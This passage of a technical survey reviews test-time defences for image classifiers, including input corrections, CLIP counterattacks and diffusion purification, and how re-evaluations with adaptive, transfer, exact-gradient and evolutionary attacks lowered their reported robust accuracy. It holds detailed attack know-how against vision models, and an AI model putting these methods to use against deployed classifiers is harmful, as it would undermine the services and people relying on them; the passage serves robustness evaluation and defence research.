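PGD fails here because the correction flattens the loss. In a two-class model with p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the score, the gradient of the loss with respect to the score has size 1 − p. At a score of 2, this is 0.12. If the correction raises the score to 20, the gradient shrinks to about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds p to exactly 1. The loss is then zero and the attacker has no gradient to use. Black-box attacks that rely on confidence scores have the same problem.

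Alfarra and colleagues reported 79.2% robust accuracy against a set of attacks that did not include transfer attacks, although they acknowledged that a transfer attack would get around the defence. They also tried attacks that use only the predicted label, which lowered accuracy only from 88.0% on clean images to 86.0%, both with the correction and without it (the static model). Croce and colleagues ran RayS, a more efficient attack of this kind, with 10,000 queries per image, and accuracy was 66.6% for both models. A transfer attack from the static model lowered both to 63.7%.

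This also limits Alfarra and colleagues' practical argument for the defence, which is that commercial services expose only predictions. If a service returns only labels, the correction changes nothing the attacker can observe. It can slow an attacker only if the service also returns scores and the attacker relies on them.

### Agreement between augmented views

Shi, Holtz and Mishne proposed a correction based on self-supervision in *Online Adversarial Purification based on Self-Supervision*. Its best version on CIFAR-10 solves

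minimise ‖f(a₁(x′ + d)) − f(a₂(x′ + d))‖₂ over d, subject to ‖d‖ ≤ ε_d,

where a₁ and a₂ are two augmentations of the same image. They train the network to classify and to satisfy this agreement at the same time, in the hope that both tasks will come to depend on the same features. At test time, the defence runs five PGD steps for each of eleven values of ε_d and keeps the result with the lowest loss.

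The weakness of this proxy objective is that a misclassified image can still satisfy it. If the model classifies two views of an attacked cat image as "dog" with the same scores, the views agree perfectly and the loss is zero. The attacker only has to find an image that the model misclassifies in the same way across views.

The reported 51.02% came from FGSM perturbations computed on the static model. FGSM often did more damage than PGD in this evaluation, which is a warning sign because PGD takes many gradient steps instead of one and should do at least as much damage.

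Croce and colleagues attacked the full defence with 1,000 iterations of APGD. They improved on the usual form of BPDA by averaging the gradients over all the intermediate images in the correction, instead of using only the gradient for the final corrected image. This pushes the whole correction path towards a wrong label. The attack reduced robust accuracy to 3.7%.

Two more of the nine defences correct the input with gradients. AID-Purifier, by Hwang, Lee and Rhee, trains a discriminator to tell attacked images from clean ones, then takes ten PGD steps to make the discriminator classify each image as clean. The table compares transfer attacks with direct attacks on the defence, at a budget of 8/255 for the two CIFAR datasets and 12/255 for SVHN.

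| Dataset | AID-Purifier, direct attack | AID-Purifier, transfer attack | Static model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 29.1% | 62.0% | 10.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.8% | 56.0% | 49.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 18.2% | 32.3% | 23.3% |

On the two CIFAR datasets, the correction lowered robust accuracy by about five points, which fits the idea that a predictable correction adds to the attacker's budget. It clearly helped only on SVHN, where a longer attack reduced robust accuracy from 29.1% to 25.0%, still well above the static model. But that static model was unusually weak, and Croce and colleagues note that ordinary adversarial training gives more than 40%.

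The other correction, by Qian and colleagues, takes a single gradient step on a similar discriminator. Its reported accuracy of 65.07% fell to 12.6% in re-evaluation, compared with 7.7% for its static model. The attack needed no approximation because a single step is easy to differentiate.

Croce and colleagues found that the test-time defence gave no improvement in any of the five cases where the static model was already adversarially robust. They suggested that a defence might still succeed if its extra computation forced the attacker to use even more.

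### Static models since 2022

Static models have improved since these results. In 2022, the strongest static model that Croce and colleagues tested had 66.56% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. By 2024, the best static models on RobustBench had passed 70% at the same budget of 8/255, which is more than Mao and colleagues, Wu and colleagues or Shi and colleagues had claimed even before the re-evaluation. A new correction on CIFAR-10 therefore has to improve a network this strong, but most recent work has tested on weaker ones.

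### Raising entropy, then lowering it

One recent correction is REAL, which *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* introduced in July 2025. It adds the two entropy stages to an existing correction. If J is the loss of that correction and H is the entropy of the network's prediction, the defence first minimises J − β₁H and then J + β₂H. The weights depend on V, which is the entropy rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

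β₁ = 0.25 · (1 − V)² and β₂ = 0.25 · V².

For a very confident prediction with V = 0.1, β₁ is about 0.2 and β₂ is 0.0025. The first stage therefore acts mainly on confident predictions and the second on uncertain ones. Each stage takes three gradient steps, and the defence runs both stages for up to five rounds, or at most 30 steps.

The defence stops early if J is low and either the entropy is low or the label has changed. Stopping when the label changes assumes that the original label was wrong, much as in the method of Morimoto and colleagues. An image that starts with low J and low entropy goes through uncorrected.

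When combined with Shi and colleagues' correction, REAL raised the lowest accuracy over seven attacks on CIFAR-10 from 51.0% to 58.3%, while clean accuracy fell from 84.1% to 78.8%. When it was combined with Mao and colleagues' correction, on a network without adversarial training, the lowest accuracy rose from 16.0% to 29.8% and clean accuracy fell from 74.9% to 64.9%. None of these attacks took the correction into account.

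An ablation shows how much each part contributed to the combination with Shi and colleagues.

| Parts in use | Clean accuracy | Lowest accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 86.4% | 0.0% |
| Entropy stages only | 44.7% | 21.0% |
| Agreement loss only | 84.1% | 51.0% |
| Both | 84.2% | 54.4% |
| Both, with repeated rounds and stopping rule | 77.8% | 58.1% |
| Full method, with adaptive weights | 78.8% | 58.3% |

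With entropy alone, the correction recovers the right class for some attacked images but causes almost half of the clean ones to be misclassified, roughly as the six-coordinate example suggests. Most of the useful information comes from the agreement loss. When REAL used image reconstruction as the auxiliary task instead, adding the entropy stages lowered worst-case accuracy from 17.3% to 12.6%, and only the repeated rounds and stopping rule raised it to 31.8%.

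One of the team's two adaptive attacks tries to fool the classifier while keeping J low and entropy high, so that the image does not look like a typical attack. Putting some weight on entropy made the attack stronger, but more weight made it weaker. The team takes this as evidence of robustness, but it may only show that high entropy is the wrong target. The defence leaves an image alone when J and entropy are both low, so an attacker might do better by aiming for a confident wrong prediction with a low J.

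The other attack is the one that Croce and colleagues used against Shi and colleagues, with gradients averaged over the intermediate images.

| Defence | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-28-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% | 17.2% |
| Shi and colleagues | 3.6% | 11.3% |
| Shi and colleagues with REAL | 18.7% | 20.5% |

The improvement in accuracy over the undefended network is 14.7 points on the smaller network and 3.3 on the larger one. Even these gains are doubtful, because the attack was evidently not working at full strength. After 1,000 iterations it left the undefended networks at 4.0% and 17.2% accuracy, whereas elsewhere in the same experiments 20 steps of plain PGD reduced undefended networks of both kinds to less than 0.2%.

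The team says the gain comes partly from the two entropy stages making it harder for the attacker to find a gradient direction. Hard-to-find gradients also protected the anti-adversary defence until someone used a different attack.

### Counterattacks for CLIP

Test-time counterattacks (TTC), which Xing and colleagues proposed for CLIP in 2025, had by far the best objective in their comparison of corrections. If h(x) is the vector that CLIP's image encoder computes for an image, TTC solves

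maximise ‖h(x′ + d) − h(x′)‖₂ over d, subject to ‖d‖ ≤ 4/255.

The distance is zero at d = 0, so the search starts from random noise. The objective only moves the image away from where the attacker left it, on the theory that the attacker has trapped it in a bad region. It does not steer the image towards the right class.

Moving clean images in this way would harm them, so TTC first tests each image with random noise n and measures

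τ = ‖h(x′ + n) − h(x′)‖ / ‖h(x′)‖.

Xing and colleagues found that small noise changes the vector less for attacked images than for clean ones, which they call "false stability". Their explanation is that PGD follows one steep direction to its end, and random noise has hardly any component in that direction. If τ is 0.2 or more, TTC treats the image as clean and adds only the noise. (Wu and colleagues had found the opposite with hedge defence, that attacked images are more sensitive to small noise than clean ones.)

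Xing and colleagues measured TTC's 39.2% average robust accuracy against an attack budget of only 1/255. At 4/255, they increased the correction steps from two to five. Robust accuracy rose from 0.1% to 20.6%, compared with 1.2% for hedge defence and 0.5% for anti-adversary. But clean accuracy fell from 61.5% to 56.0% on average, and from 59.7% to 34.0% on ImageNet.

Static versions of CLIP do not reach the accuracy seen on CIFAR-10. At 4/255, the best adversarially trained version in the same comparison had 10.7% robust accuracy and 37.6% clean accuracy. TTC looks better than adversarial training here, but the attacker had full knowledge of the static models and did not know about TTC.

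TTC also helps less when the network is already robust. At 1/255, it raised the accuracy of two adversarially trained versions of CLIP from 26.5% to 29.1% and from 28.8% to 30.8%. A third version, whose training kept it more sensitive to small pixel changes, gained nearly 14 points.

Xing and colleagues describe how an adaptive attack could work but give no results for one. The attacker would replace the correction with a single step,

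x + d₀ + η∇‖h(x + d₀) − h(x)‖,

where d₀ is random noise and η a step size, and run PGD through this expression. The noise test offers another way in. An attacker who makes the image sensitive enough to noise would raise τ above 0.2 and switch the correction off, and random noise alone gave almost no robustness in their experiments.

### A stronger attack on TTC, and its successor

In *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, Kim and Um (2026) tested TTC against 100 steps of PGD instead of 10. At a budget of 4/255, TTC's average accuracy over ten datasets was 6.8%. The attack did not account for the correction, so TTC can fail even without an adaptive attack.

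The comparison may be somewhat unfair to TTC. Kim and Um used its default settings and got 81.9% clean accuracy on a dataset of pet photographs. Xing and colleagues got 83.4% on that dataset with two correction steps and 64.7% with five, so Kim and Um probably used two. Xing and colleagues recommend more steps for the attack that Kim and Um tested.

Their own method, multi-view guided adaptive counterattack (MAC), keeps the objective of TTC but applies it to two versions of the image, the original and a randomly altered copy. It takes four gradient steps with a budget of 8/255 and averages CLIP's scores for the two results. MAC also replaces the noise test. It applies a further random alteration to each version, such as blurring or a slight rotation, and measures the relative change c in its vector. It then multiplies the correction by

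w = 1 / (1 + e^(−(c − 0.7)/0.01)).

What Kim and Um call soft weighting is close to a hard threshold, since the weight rises from 0.12 at c = 0.68 to 0.88 at c = 0.72. On average, c increases with the strength of the attack, so attacked images are unusually sensitive to these alterations, even though Xing and colleagues found them unusually stable under small noise.

The table shows average accuracy over the ten datasets. R-TPT adjusts CLIP's text prompts for each image, and MTA combines many altered copies of the image without correcting them. DI²-FGSM randomly transforms the image during the attack so that the perturbation transfers better to other models.

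| Defence | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack | DI²-FGSM | Attack adapted to MAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TTC | 6.8% | 8.4% | 5.1% | 2.4% |
| MTA | 25.8% | 32.5% | 14.5% | 29.8% |
| R-TPT | 37.5% | 43.4% | 20.8% | 36.2% |
| MAC | 45.2% | 47.4% | 21.3% | 17.5% |

MAC is a large improvement over TTC under plain PGD, and its clean accuracy of 58.7% is almost the same as undefended CLIP's 58.9%. However, every defence did better under AutoAttack than under PGD, as in the first evaluation of Mao and colleagues. Undefended CLIP gets about 41% of the clean images wrong. AutoAttack may have returned these images unperturbed, and a defence could then classify some of them correctly. On the other images, AutoAttack may also have stopped just across the decision boundary, where its perturbations are easy to undo.

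DI²-FGSM cut MAC's accuracy by more than half without using knowledge of the defence. The adapted attack, which uses BPDA to compute gradients through MAC, reduced accuracy to 17.5%. Kim and Um emphasise that this is still well above the 2.4% for TTC, but the attack targeted MAC and not TTC, so the comparison is weak evidence of which is harder to break. MAC also uses new random alterations for every image, and an attack that averaged over enough of them might lower its accuracy further.

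## Corrections guided by a diffusion model

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates images by removing noise. Its developers add Gaussian noise to clean images in many small steps, until only noise is left, and train the network to predict the noise at each stage. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the noise it predicts at each step. Defenders use this denoising to clean up attacked images, a technique called adversarial purification.

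Write D(z, σ) for the model's estimate of the clean picture behind a noisy image z, where σ is the strength of the noise. An ideal denoiser satisfies Tweedie's formula,

D(z, σ) = z + σ² ∇ log p_σ(z),

where p_σ(z) is the probability density of z among natural images with that much noise added. The step from the noisy image to the denoised one therefore points towards more probable images. This gives the defender a proxy objective, J(x) = −log p(x), that needs neither the label nor the classifier.

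A picture of a dog can be as probable as a picture of a cat, so purifiers rely on the attacked image still being much closer to the right picture than to a wrong one.

The simplest purifiers run a fixed denoising procedure. DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues proposed in 2022, adds noise to drown out the perturbation, then denoises the image in about 100 steps and classifies the result. The amount of noise is moderate because too little leaves the perturbation in place and too much erases the contents of the picture. DiffPure does not minimise an objective for each image, whereas other purifiers start from the received image and change it repeatedly to lower J, as Mao and colleagues do with their contrastive loss.

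### Re-evaluating DiffPure

Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure achieved 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, using a static model that has almost no robust accuracy on its own. A proper attack on DiffPure needs the gradient through every denoising step, and storing the network's internal values for all of them takes a great deal of memory. Nie and colleagues saved memory with the adjoint method, which approximates the gradient.

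*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questioned how diffusion-based purifiers had been tested and found that PGD was more effective against them than AutoAttack. Later that year, *DiffAttack* (2023) reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 46.88%.

DiffPure's accuracy under attack depends on how the attacker calls the adjoint method. Yeh, Yu and Lu (2025), in *Test-Time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost*, called it once per denoising step instead of once for the whole run. Accuracy fell from 76.56% to 64.06% on 64 CIFAR-10 images, and from 46.88% to 28.13% on ImageNet.

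*Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) computes exact gradients. Its attack saves only the intermediate images, then recomputes one denoising step at a time while working backwards. This takes more computation, but the memory needed for gradients no longer grows with the number of steps. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for DiffPure and for a purifier that uses a discrete-time diffusion model (DDPM).

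| Purifier | DiffAttack, as first reported | DiffAttack, rechecked | Exact gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 46.88% | 61.57% | 42.75% |
| DDPM purifier | 54.69% | 67.65% | 35.29% |

The rechecked figures are higher because Du and colleagues also changed how they count successes. Purification is random, so the same image can be labeled correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. They argue that counting an attack as successful after the first wrong label exaggerates its strength, so they instead average the predictions from 50 purifications.

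However, a defender who purifies each submission only once does not benefit from that average. If an attacked image gets the right label in 90% of independent runs, an attacker who submits it ten times has a 65% chance of at least one error. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, attribute inflated results to inaccurate gradients and to testing a single random purification, and conclude that diffusion purification fails when resubmission is taken into account. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, raise the same objection. They add that averaging gradients over random runs, as EOT does, can weaken an attack, so their attack concentrates on the vulnerable runs. Averaging 50 predictions would largely remove the advantage of resubmitting, but would take 50 times the computation.

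DiffPure appears much more robust under BPDA, at around 81%. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) attributes this to BPDA's usual assumption that the defence leaves the image unchanged. That is roughly true of blurring or JPEG compression, but diffusion purifiers alter even clean images considerably. *PurSAMERE* (2026) reports 69.08% for a purifier that minimises expected reconstruction error, but this figure comes from a BPDA attack, so it may be lower under an attack that uses exact gradients.

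Attacks that use exact gradients also need enough iterations. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) continued such an attack to 180 iterations in a test on only 20 web-shop pages. One purifier's accuracy fell by a further 15 points and another's by 2.5.

DiffPure still does better than most of the corrections that Croce and colleagues re-evaluated. It raises a network's accuracy under attack from almost zero to 42.75%, though adversarially trained static models reach 65% to 70% at the same budget. It is less clear that DiffPure undoes the perturbation. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested diffusion-based purifiers in a deterministic setting and concluded that they evade attacks mainly through randomness and cannot remove perturbations. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* likewise found that purification usually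 smooths a perturbation and seldom restores the network's original response.

### TARO: optimising over several noise levels

Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, optimise the image itself, using denoised versions at two or three noise levels. The two-level version, TARO-2, repeats these steps 20 times on CIFAR-10:

1. Choose a noise level t from a schedule that falls from 0.25 to 0.
2. Make two noisy copies of the current image, one at level t and one at the higher level √(2t). Denoise both to get a fine estimate u_f and a coarse estimate u_c.
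3. Form the target u_c + γ(u_f − u_c), with γ = 1.4.
4. Move the image towards the target by taking a gradient step on ‖target − x‖², treating the target as fixed.

The coarse estimate should contain less of the perturbation but also less detail, and the fine estimate restores that detail. If a pixel is 0.50 in the coarse estimate and 0.60 in the fine one, its target is 0.64. Because the target is fixed, the gradient is 2(x − target), and the defender needs no backward pass through the denoiser. Each run takes 40 forward passes, and the main tests average over 20 runs.

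The second noise level adds little under the usual ℓ∞ budget. At γ = 1 the coarse estimate cancels out, leaving the fine estimate alone as the target, and robust accuracy is 85.93%. At γ = 1.5 it is 87.04%, but this figure varies by 1.8 points between trials. Accuracy falls to 73.56% at γ = 0.5, which gives the coarse estimate more influence. A third noise level adds 0.3 points in the main test. The coarse estimate helps more against ℓ₂ attacks, which limit the overall size of the perturbation. Against these attacks, accuracy rises from 63.40% at γ = 1 to 72.91% at γ = 2.

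The main baselines are DiffPure, Score-Opt and AAOpt. Score-Opt also optimises the image, but with one noise level at a time. AAOpt, an earlier method by the same two researchers, adds a network trained on attacked images. This network estimates how much the difference between the received and corrected images resembles an adversarial perturbation. TARO-2-AA combines it with TARO. The table shows robust accuracy for a perturbation budget of 8/255, except in the ℓ₂ row, where the budget is 0.5. Every attack uses EOT. Imagenette is a small subset of ImageNet.

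| Test | DiffPure | Score-Opt-O | AAOpt | TARO-2 | TARO-2-AA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 51.25% | 64.96% | 85.12% | 88.27% | 86.91% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD (ℓ₂) | 82.11% | 79.09% | 86.40% | 69.21% | 88.19% |
| CIFAR-10, BPDA | 81.40% | 81.36% | 91.36% | 88.90% | 92.49% |
| CIFAR-100, BPDA | not tested | 66.11% | 66.20% | 66.71% | 70.65% |
| Imagenette, PGD | not tested | 69.5% | 66.4% | 72.3% | 67.3% |
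| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack with full gradients | not tested | 74.22% | 85.54% | 71.09% | 87.50% |

TARO-2 also keeps 93.4% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. The first row probably overstates its large advantage over adversarial training, because the PGD attack on CIFAR-10 approximates the gradient of the whole correction by that of a single step. When the attack followed gradients through the complete optimisation, TARO-2 fell to 71.09%, slightly below Score-Opt-O. That test used only 128 images, so the gap between the two methods is four images, but TARO-2's 17-point drop from its first-row figure is too large to dismiss.

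Wesego and Rooshenas explain why such approximations are dangerous. Suppose one correction step is x − η∇J(x). Its derivative is

I − η∇²J(x),

where I is the identity matrix and ∇²J contains the second derivatives. If the attack code treats ∇J as a constant, which is the default in the popular software library PyTorch, the second term disappears. The attacker then cannot tell how the correction will respond to a change in the image.

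They found this error in the evaluation of CLIPure, which uses CLIP to optimise images. The reported robust accuracy of its two versions on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack was 91.1% and 88.0%. Restoring the missing term reduced both to 0.0%.

TARO-2-AA was more robust than TARO-2 under full gradients, at 87.50%. However, it depends on a network trained on known attacks, and an attacker could try to make perturbations that this network does not recognise. The full-gradient test also used AutoAttack, but the 2023 re-evaluation found PGD more effective against diffusion purifiers, so a long PGD attack with full gradients would be a more convincing test.

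TARO-2-AA also kept 90.1% accuracy against the low-frequency attack from Kassis and colleagues, which reduced the accuracy of a version of DiffPure to zero. That attack spreads smooth changes across the image and limits them by how visible they are rather than by 8/255, so these figures shouldn't be ranked with results measured under the 8/255 limit. The test used 64 images per trial.

### Super-resolution without gradient guidance

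*Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls its defence "gradient-free" because it does not compute gradients to steer the diffusion model. MimicDiffusion, an earlier purifier, computes such gradients to keep its output similar to the received image. The 2025 defence does not use evolutionary search either, since it has no population or fitness function.

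The defence first blurs the image, a step the team calls anti-aliasing. On ImageNet, it replaces each pixel with the average of the other pixels in the 3-by-5 block around it. A diffusion model called ResShift then restores the lost detail in 15 steps. ResShift was built for super-resolution, which turns a small or blurred picture into a sharp one, and was trained on clean images.

The table gives robust accuracy and purification time per image. The budget is 8/255 except for PGD on ImageNet, where it is 4/255.

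| Dataset | Method | AutoAttack | PGD with EOT | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DiffPure | 71.03% | 46.84% | 0.6 s |
| CIFAR-10 | MimicDiffusion | 75.45% | 68.20% | 2.6 s |
| CIFAR-10 | Dai and colleagues | 82.02% | 80.86% | 0.07 s |
| ImageNet | DiffPure | 43.89% | 38.71% | 13.3 s |
| ImageNet | MimicDiffusion | 61.53% | 52.66% | 146.1 s |
| ImageNet | Dai and colleagues | 67.61% | 66.87% | 1.1 s |

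Fine-tuning ResShift to undo this particular blur raises accuracy by up to 3.6 points. The method's speed is impressive and follows from its design, but the accuracy figures are doubtful. The blurring code overwrites values in memory, which stops the software from tracing gradients through it, so Dai and colleagues computed the attacker's gradients only through the diffusion part. They present this as a strength, writing that the operations "block gradient propagation to the attacker".

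A real attacker can rewrite the code. Averaging neighbouring pixels is a linear operation with an exact, simple gradient. *NADD* (2026) makes a similar complaint about an earlier purifier, GDMP, saying that masking the diffusion model's gradients is unrealistic in a white-box attack.

The ablation suggests that the blocked gradient explains much of the gain. Under AutoAttack on ImageNet, accuracy is 41.23% with super-resolution alone, about the same as DiffPure, 55.85% with blurring alone, and 67.61% with both. But a blur followed by an ordinary classifier is still an ordinary classifier, so an attacker with its gradients should be able to reduce its accuracy to nearly zero.

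Simply rounding pixel values to whole numbers restored the right label for about 38% of the attacked images. Dai and colleagues accept that an adaptive attack could overcome rounding, or even a Gaussian blur, but they consider their own filter more resilient. They report no test against an attack that uses gradients through the filter. They recommend using the purified images mainly to detect attacks, because the image quality can be low.

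### The opposite adversarial path

Yeh and colleagues try to push the image beyond its clean version, further from the decision boundary. During training, where the label y is available, they run PGD in reverse:

xᵏ = Π(xᵏ⁻¹ − α · sign(∇L(xᵏ⁻¹, y))).

Each step lowers the loss for the true class. Three steps before the attack raised an ordinary network's robust accuracy from 0.18% to 83.64%, and 20 steps raised it to 100%. The defender won't have the true label at test time, so these figures mostly show how much knowing it helps.

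The defence therefore trains a second network to turn attacked images into these over-corrected ones. It then runs a diffusion model and uses the trained network to adjust the direction of each denoising step. Against PGD attacks not adapted to the defence, one denoising step worked best, raising accuracy from 73.13% to 86.10%. With seven steps, accuracy fell to 56.21%.

The full system adds a second diffusion path. It recolours the received image to match a reference picture from a fixed set with one per class, then purifies both the original and the recoloured version. It then transfers the colours of the purified original to the purified recoloured version and repeats the process. This design is partly intended to slow adaptive attacks. The table shows CIFAR-10 results, with attack time per image.

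| Attack | DiffPure accuracy | Two-path accuracy | DiffPure attack time | Two-path attack time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA with EOT | 80.92% | 81.25% | 593 s | 6,881 s |
| PGD with EOT | 46.88% | 53.12% | 3,633 s | 22,722 s |
| DiffAttack | 46.88% | 93.75% | not given | 20,397 s |

The 93.75% under DiffAttack is not a reliable measure of robustness because, as Yeh and colleagues note, the attack targets only one of the system's two paths. Under PGD, the system's accuracy is six points higher than DiffPure's, but both accuracies are multiples of 1/32, so the difference could be as small as two images. Yeh and colleagues also acknowledge that they may have overestimated robustness, since their attacks approximate the gradient.

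This leaves the attack time of more than six hours per image. Making attacks slow is a reasonable aim, and Croce and colleagues left open the possibility that a defence could succeed this way. But the defence becomes slower too. In a separate timing test, adding the second path about tripled attack time, from 2,509 to 7,517 seconds, and about doubled purification time, from 35 to 73 seconds.

The defender also has to purify every image, attacked or not. On those timings, the second path adds more computation for the attacker than for the defender only if at least one image in 133 is an attack. The measured time applies to one attack, and a transfer attack or a more efficient way of computing gradients could take much less time. Slow attacks also make a defence harder to evaluate, because researchers have time for fewer images and fewer iterations.

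## How much computation evolutionary and gradient search need

Forward passes are a fairer unit than seconds for comparing evolved and gradient-based corrections, because running time also depends on the hardware and the code. Each backward pass counts as about two forward passes.

### Counting passes

In training, a backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass. At each layer, it computes one gradient for the layer's inputs and another for its weights, and each takes about as much arithmetic as the layer's forward pass.

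A genetic algorithm with 50 candidates and 40 generations makes 50 × 40 = 2,000 forward passes per image. A gradient method with 20 steps makes 20 forward and 20 backward passes, plus one forward pass to classify the result:

21 + 2 × 20 = 61.

The genetic algorithm therefore does about 33 times as much work.

The true ratio is probably higher, because an input correction doesn't change the weights, so the defender can skip computing their gradients. Hedge defence makes 21 forward and 20 backward passes, and Croce and colleagues found that it took 46 times as long as the static model. A backward pass therefore takes about as long as 1.25 forward passes, which makes the ratio about 43.

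The table compares the count with the inference times that Croce and colleagues measured, both as multiples of the static model's.

| Correction | Forward passes | Backward passes | Cost by the count | Measured time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-adversary | 4 | 2 | 8 | 8× |
| Hedge defence | 21 | 20 | 61 | 46× |
| Mao and colleagues | 161 | 160 | 481 | 407× |
| Shi and colleagues | 111 | 110 | 331 | 518× |

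The anti-adversary figure includes a forward pass that the released code runs unnecessarily. Mao and colleagues' correction is slow because each of its 40 steps processes four augmented copies of the image. Shi and colleagues use only five steps, but they process two views and repeat the search for eleven budgets.

The number of passes only roughly predicts running time. Croce and colleagues note that the network's architecture, the hardware and the quality of the code also affect it. One defence that corrects internal activations took 59 times as long as its static model, though its five forward and four backward passes count as only 13. An evolved correction with 2,000 passes would still probably be several times slower than anything in the table, and RAILS can use far more passes.

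### What parallel hardware changes

A graphics processor can evaluate the 50 candidates in a generation as a single batch, because they do not depend on one another. The generations have to run in order, because the algorithm breeds each one from the last. If a batch of 50 took no longer than a single image, 40 generations would take as long as 40 forward passes. Gradient steps also run in order, and 20 of them take as long as about 61 forward passes, so the genetic algorithm could finish first.

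This only helps if the processor would otherwise be idle, because the total work is still 2,000 passes and a busy service already fills its processor with batches of different images. Niu and colleagues processed 50,000 images in batches of 64. One forward pass per image took 119 seconds in total, while their CMA-ES method, which used 28 passes per image, took 3,386 seconds, or 28 times as long.

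Evolutionary search can use much less memory than gradient search on large batches, but this advantage disappears or reverses when a defender corrects one image at a time. The saving arises because a backward pass needs the network's internal activations, which a forward pass can discard. On batches of 64 images, Niu and colleagues measured 832 MB for CMA-ES and 5,165 MB for TENT, a standard gradient method. For a single image, TENT needed only 426 MB, compared with 346 MB for a plain forward pass. A genetic algorithm that evaluated 50 candidates at once would need more than either, since plain forward passes took 579 MB for a batch of 32 and 819 MB for a batch of 64.

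### Why the number of pixels matters

Suppose a search moves the correction in a random direction and keeps the change if the objective improves. In d dimensions, the squared cosine of the angle between a random direction and the gradient averages 1/d. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a random direction is typically about 89 degrees away from the gradient. Most of each step is therefore perpendicular to the gradient and does little to improve the objective, and the useful fraction shrinks as images get larger.

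*Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (2013) compares search with and without gradients on convex problems, which have no misleading local optima. To get within a distance a of the best value, a gradient method needs on the order of 1/a² steps, while a method that compares two function values per step needs on the order of d/a², where d is the number of input dimensions. Apart from logarithmic factors, no algorithm restricted to such comparisons can do better in the worst case. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to input correction, because the objective isn't convex, but a genetic algorithm gets no extra information that would let it avoid the factor of d.

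Search can be easier than the number of pixels suggests if the objective changes mainly along a few directions. *FOZO* (Wang and Wang, 2026) derives a bound for estimated gradients that depends on the number of these directions instead of d. *Subspace Optimization for Backpropagation-Free Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Cygert and Masana, 2026) found that 566 directions accounted for 90% of the variation in the gradients of 24,576 network parameters. Both studies adapted networks to ordinary image corruption, so it is unclear whether corrections for attacked images have so few important directions.

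### GenAttack

The best evidence on how many evaluations a genetic algorithm needs in image space comes from an attack. Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *GenAttack*, evolved perturbations that make a classifier choose a particular wrong class. Their attacker sees the score for each class but has no access to gradients. The fitness of a candidate is

log pₜ − log Σ pₖ,

where pₜ is the score for the target class and the sum covers all the other classes.

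The population contains only six images. In each generation, the algorithm keeps the fittest image unchanged and fills the other five places with children. It breeds them much as RAILS does, but clips them to the perturbation budget. As printed, its crossover rule has the same flaw as the one in RAILS. The algorithm stops when the target class has the highest score.

The table shows the results for images with randomly chosen target classes. The medians cover successful attacks only.

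| Dataset | Values per perturbation | Budget | Success rate | Median evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.30 | 100% | 996 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.05 | 96.5% | 804 |
| ImageNet, full resolution | 268,203 | 0.05 | 100% | 97,493 |
| ImageNet, coarse grid | about 27,600 | 0.05 | 100% | 11,081 |

In the last row, the algorithm evolves noise on a coarse grid, apparently 96 by 96 pixels, and enlarges it to the size of the image. The number of values fell about tenfold and the number of evaluations about ninefold, though some of the drop in evaluations may come from another change, which reduces mutation when progress stalls. From CIFAR-10 to full-resolution ImageNet, the number of values rose 87-fold and the number of evaluations 121-fold, but the networks and the number of classes also differed. Both comparisons are roughly consistent with the number of evaluations growing in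 proportion to the number of values.

On CIFAR-10, the attack needed fewer evaluations than the image has values. This is consistent with the theory because the attacker only has to cross a decision boundary and can stop well short of the best possible perturbation.

Alzantot and colleagues emphasise that an earlier attack, ZOO, needed about two million evaluations on CIFAR-10, over 2,500 times as many as GenAttack. ZOO estimates the gradient one pixel value at a time, using two evaluations for each. A full estimate for one of their ImageNet pictures would take 536,406 evaluations, so ZOO updates only some of the values at each step. Two better methods of estimating gradients, published at about the same time as GenAttack, needed 13,099 and 14,737 evaluations on ImageNet. GenAttack needed 11,081, which is only 15% to 25% fewer, so most of its advantage over ZOO came from avoiding an inefficient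 estimator rather than from using evolution.

A defender who knew the right class would face much the same search problem as this attacker, so 2,000 evaluations would often be enough for a CIFAR-10 image but far too few for a large photograph. An attacked image may be close to its true class, which would make that class easier to reach than a random one.

Alzantot and colleagues allowed their attack up to 100,000 evaluations for difficult images on the two smaller datasets and a million on ImageNet. An attacker can stop as soon as the model predicts the target class, but a defender has no equivalent signal. A defence with a fixed number of generations has to run all of them on every image, including clean ones, and a stopping rule based on the proxy objective may stop at the wrong label.

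In a test on 20 images, larger populations reached the target in fewer generations but used more evaluations in total. A defender with idle parallel hardware might still prefer a large population because it shortens the wait. Alzantot and colleagues chose a population of six, at which 804 evaluations take about 134 sequential generations and 11,081 take more than 1,800.

### Attacking transformations that have no gradient

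Evolutionary search doesn't need gradients, which makes it attractive to defenders but also helps attackers. Alzantot and colleagues tested GenAttack on three of the fixed input transformations that Guo and colleagues proposed as defences. Bit-depth reduction rounds pixel values to fewer levels, and JPEG compression discards fine detail. Total variance minimisation (TVM) randomly drops half the pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest.

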